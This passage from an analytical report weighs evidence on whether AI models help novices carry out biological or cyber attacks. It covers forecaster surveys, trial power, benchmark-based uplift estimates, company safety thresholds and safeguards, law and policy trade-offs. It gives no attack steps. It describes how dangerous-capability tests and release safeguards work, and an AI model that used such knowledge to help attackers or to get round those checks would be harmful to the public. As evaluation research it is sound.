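The institute also asked how forecasters would react if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median outbreak forecast was 0.3 per cent if only 5 per cent of novices with AI succeeded. It rose to 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of those with only the internet, and to 1.3 per cent if 50 per cent succeeded. The forecast therefore roughly doubled with a fivefold gain in laboratory success and roughly quadrupled with a tenfold gain.

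These three figures lie almost on a straight line, which starts at 0.2 per cent and rises by 0.02 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in the share of novices who succeed. On this reading, about two-thirds of the risk at 5 per cent success doesn't depend on novices' skill. If five times as many novices succeed, the remaining third grows from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, which brings the total to 0.7 per cent. The fixed part makes sense because Parry and colleagues counted accidents such as laboratory leaks as human-caused, and because states and trained biologists need less help than novices. But the line runs through three medians from people who disagree widely, so it may not describe how any one of them reasoned.

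Forecasters may also have expected models to improve by 2028. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 0.2 per cent if models never help novices much and 1 per cent if they do, and thinks there is a one in four chance that they will. The overall forecast is then 0.4 per cent. A trial that proves models help raises it to 1 per cent, which is 2.5 times as high, even though models that help novices multiply the risk by five.

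The trial tasks also cover only part of an attack. After learning the result, forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' ability to complete a full virus-reconstruction protocol much more than their estimates of outbreak risk.

Righetti's model of lone attackers gives a steeper relationship, in which an elevenfold rise in the number of capable people raises the annual chance of an epidemic about sevenfold. The model excludes accidents and attacks by states, so less of the total risk stays fixed as that number rises. He estimates that this rise would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion in damages. Since the annual probability rises by 0.85 percentage points, this implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed his work gave similar median estimates, though all were very uncertain.

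An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. That is a fivefold increase, whereas a fivefold laboratory effect only doubled the estimate in the later survey. This is odd, because laboratory work is closer to a real attack than a written test is. However, the surveys used different people and slightly different definitions, and the earlier one combined several abilities. Forecasters in the later survey may also have noticed that models had already done well on written tests without an epidemic following. Most people in the earlier survey had not expected the abilities it described before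 2030, but models already had some of them.

### How long a null result stays informative

How much one trial should change someone's mind depends on how large an effect it could have detected. Suppose a forecaster initially thought AI was equally likely to triple the odds of success or to make no difference. A trial of Active Site's size, with the completion rate it observed, would miss a tripling 27 per cent of the time. A null result should therefore cut the forecaster's belief in a tripling from 50 to about 22 per cent. If the forecaster had instead thought a doubling and no difference equally likely, the belief in a doubling should fall only to about 40 per cent, because the trial would miss a doubling 64 per cent of the time.

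Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to stop reporting "no significant difference" as if it meant a model was safe. They recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers choose the largest tolerable effect in advance and check whether the data rule out anything bigger. Active Site's interval for the effect on a typical task had an upper bound of 2.62 times, so the result would have passed this check with a limit of three times but not with a limit of two.

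Even a precise result applies only to the models tested. RAND's hacking trial, published in May 2026, used models from August 2025. Sperisen and colleagues date the abilities of the agents that solved the same challenges to April 2026. Anyone who concluded from the trial on its publication that novices still couldn't complete difficult attacks was therefore about a month out of date.

A null result holds only while the obstacle that stopped the participants remains. In hacking, agents removed most of that obstacle in one step. Better models can't do much about a lack of manual laboratory skill, so the biology result should hold for longer, at least for the full sequence of steps. Completion rates near zero are also a poor guide to how close a change is. Almost nobody finished RAND's harder chains in 2025, which would have been true whether the models were one improvement away from success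 or ten.

Forecasters expect slow change in biology. After seeing the result, they gave a median forecast that 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran only from 6 to 7.5 per cent, but this close agreement doesn't mean the forecasters will be right. With 77 people in the AI group, the result would fall in that range only if exactly five succeeded, which would happen less than a fifth of the time even if the true rate were 7 per cent. Parry and colleagues also note that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, while its effect in the laboratory was smaller than they expected. It is hard to know whether forecasters are now more likely to underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks or overestimate its effect in the laboratory.

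Since trials take months and new models come out faster than that, Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating uplift between trials from benchmark scores:

*U* = *β*₁*B*₁ + *β*₂*B*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*B*ₙ

Here *U* is the predicted uplift, each *B* is a model's score on one benchmark, and each *β* is a weight learned from earlier trials. Researchers would then run human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift exceeded a limit.

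The idea is sensible, but there are few good trials from which to estimate the weights, and the method would already have failed in at least one case in each field. Weights from people using chatbots would not have predicted what happened when RAND let the models enter the commands themselves. In biology, weights from written tests would have predicted a large effect in the laboratory, where Active Site found little. A company using this method would need to repeat the human trial whenever people started using models in a new way, even if the scores had barely changed.

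### How companies define a novice

The largest AI companies account for low-skill attackers in their safety frameworks, which define when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) each set a threshold for help with weapons.

| Company | Who gets the help | Comparison | What the help leads to |
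|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Tools available in 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Not specified | Making or obtaining, and using, a chemical or biological weapon that could be catastrophic |
| Google | "low to medium resourced actors" | No generative AI | More expected harm, on a severe scale, from CBRN attacks |

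None of these thresholds covers complete beginners specifically. The philosophy and English students in the written biology trial would probably not qualify as novices under OpenAI's definition. Gupta and colleagues' study at Amazon, which was meant to make such thresholds testable, excluded anyone with a degree in the relevant science. Anthropic, however, gives an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic background. Amazon's biology study would therefore have excluded a recent biology graduate, the sort of person Anthropic is concerned about. If graduates gain more from AI than students do, the study could miss uplift that matters under Anthropic's policy.

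Google's definition is based on the attacker's resources rather than skill. A beginner who can afford to hire a biologist would need quite different help from a model than a biologist with little money. Google also has a lower "tracked" level, for when help to the same people could lead to significant but not severe harm.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe how much help is too much only with the words "meaningful" and "significantly", respectively. Amazon's study, by Gupta and colleagues, used a numerical standard, requiring a statistically significant gain of a minimum size in plans for attacks with at least 100 casualties. By this standard, it confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. OpenAI has no threshold for these weapons and treats them as a subject for further research, partly because nuclear and radiological work faces legal and physical barriers. That may be reasonable,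 since a radiological device would probably kill far fewer people than an epidemic. But it means that the study's one positive result falls outside the categories OpenAI tracks most closely.

The evidence that each company requires also differs:

- OpenAI runs automated tests with warning scores set in advance, using versions of the model that rarely refuse. An internal safety group can ask for deeper work, including laboratory studies, and then makes an overall judgement. A model above the "High" threshold needs a report on its safeguards before release.
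- Anthropic says that developers should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't specify the tests in advance. It expects to meet this standard but won't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.
- Google runs "early warning" tests that are supposed to raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold. A model that reaches it needs a safety case, while a model at the lower tracked level needs a less demanding assessment of the remaining risk.

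These rules don't require companies to run randomised trials with novices, so a company can decide whether a model helps novices without testing any. A company that waited for a trial like Active Site's could end up making decisions about models it had already replaced. Automated tests are quicker, but they measure what the model can do rather than what a person can do with it. In 2025 they would have overstated the biological risk compared with laboratory results. Overstating risk is tolerable in a warning system, though it could lead a company to distrust its own warnings.

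Outsiders also have trouble checking these judgements. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no company's model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests.

OpenAI and Google assess risk against a fixed baseline, the world before modern chatbots, so a series of small increases does not go uncounted. However, both companies consider existing AI when they decide on safeguards. Google may treat a release as adding little risk if other public models are equally capable and less protected. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after another company releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also disclose the change publicly and stay more protective than that company. These exceptions could become important as open-weight models improve.

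Anthropic has a separate threshold for skilled attackers. It covers a team with recent PhDs and millions of dollars that could use a model to replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon. Safeguards would then have to withstand such a team, a much higher standard than delaying a novice.

### Hacking thresholds

OpenAI's and Google's hacking thresholds don't mention novices. OpenAI's "High" threshold is about using AI to automate either attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of important security flaws. Google's is about greater expected harm from high-impact attacks, whoever carries them out.

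OpenAI's higher threshold, "Critical", does indirectly cover the unskilled attacker. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model can reach this threshold by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". Someone using such a model would need little more than a motive and access to it.

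On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still developing. Under its framework, development should halt until the company has worked out safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI paused activities that didn't meet its new security rules. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. Two days later it released the model widely, with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

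The release came only 27 days after the first warning. In practice, the threshold triggered more safeguards rather than limiting what the public could use. Whether that is good enough depends almost entirely on the safeguards. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, so the definitions may soon change.

These thresholds can also miss most of what low-skill hackers have done. The man who broke into 14 companies and the attacker who got into 600 firewalls chose weakly protected targets. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Losses reported to the FBI in 2025 totalled about $20 billion. Novices could double that total without coming near OpenAI's definition, and Grok's millions of sexualised images would hardly count towards it. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover smaller harms.

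### Law and official guidance

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same idea in its definition of a dual-use model, which included models that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which became law later that year, refers instead to expert-level assistance with such weapons. This standard describes the quality of the help rather than who receives it, so a regulator would not have to prove that a novice could use it. A company's model could meet that standard by giving excellent instructions that nobody inexperienced can follow, like those in parts of Amazon's study.

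SB 53 also sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from one incident. This threshold is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its policy and addresses the legal definitions in separate documents.

Gupta and colleagues cite guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, that tests of dual-use models should imitate the way people are expected to use them. For low-skill attackers in 2026, that would mean testing novices with agents as well as chatbots.

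### Restrict access early, or concentrate on defences

One policy is to restrict powerful models before anyone has proved that novices can misuse them. There are far more novices than experts, a single successful biological attack could be catastrophic, and proof may come too late to prevent one. A company can loosen a filter if a trial later finds little risk, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. OpenAI has acted partly on this reasoning. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected some of its coming models to reach the High level for biology, and that it was increasing its testing because it feared "novice uplift". The results of the laboratory trial that found little uplift came out later.

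The opposing policy is to concentrate on skilled attackers and on defences, because novices seldom complete the attacks they start. Patching software and screening buyers of dangerous DNA protect against any attacker, whichever model they use. Restrictions also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate security work.

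This choice depends heavily on the share of novices who try. In the invented figures used earlier for expected attacks, novices with AI succeeded 30 times and experts with AI 12 times. Suppose a restriction takes AI away from every novice but no expert, while a defence of similar cost stops half of all attacks. The restriction cuts the total from 42 to 14, and the defence cuts it to 21. If a tenth as many novices try, the total starts at 15. The restriction then cuts it to about 12 and the defence to 7.5, so the defence becomes the better policy even though AI helps each novice as much as before.

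The two policies also differ over who bears the burden of proof. Active Site's result is compatible with anything from AI reducing novices' success to AI more than doubling it. On this evidence, someone who wants proof of uplift before restricting a model would leave it open, while someone who wants proof that there is none would restrict it. More data of the same kind could narrow the range, but where the burden of proof should fall depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. It seems right to put most of the burden on the company releasing the model when the risk is an engineered epidemic. The case for doing so is weaker for ordinary hacking, because victims can often recover and defenders need the same tools.

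Experts in the institute's earlier survey thought that mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders, combined with safeguards on models, could bring the risk of an epidemic most of the way back to its original level. Both measures depend on wide adoption. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because it thinks the world could be less safe if a careful company stops development while others continue.

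Novices have had most of their documented successes in hacking, where restricting the leading models may help for only months, until open-weight models catch up. Restrictions could help for longer in biology, where a project takes months and many people give up, but novices there still mostly fail. This favours restricting biological help early, even while the trials remain inconclusive. In hacking, it favours using the months gained to protect the poorly defended organisations that novices can already break into.
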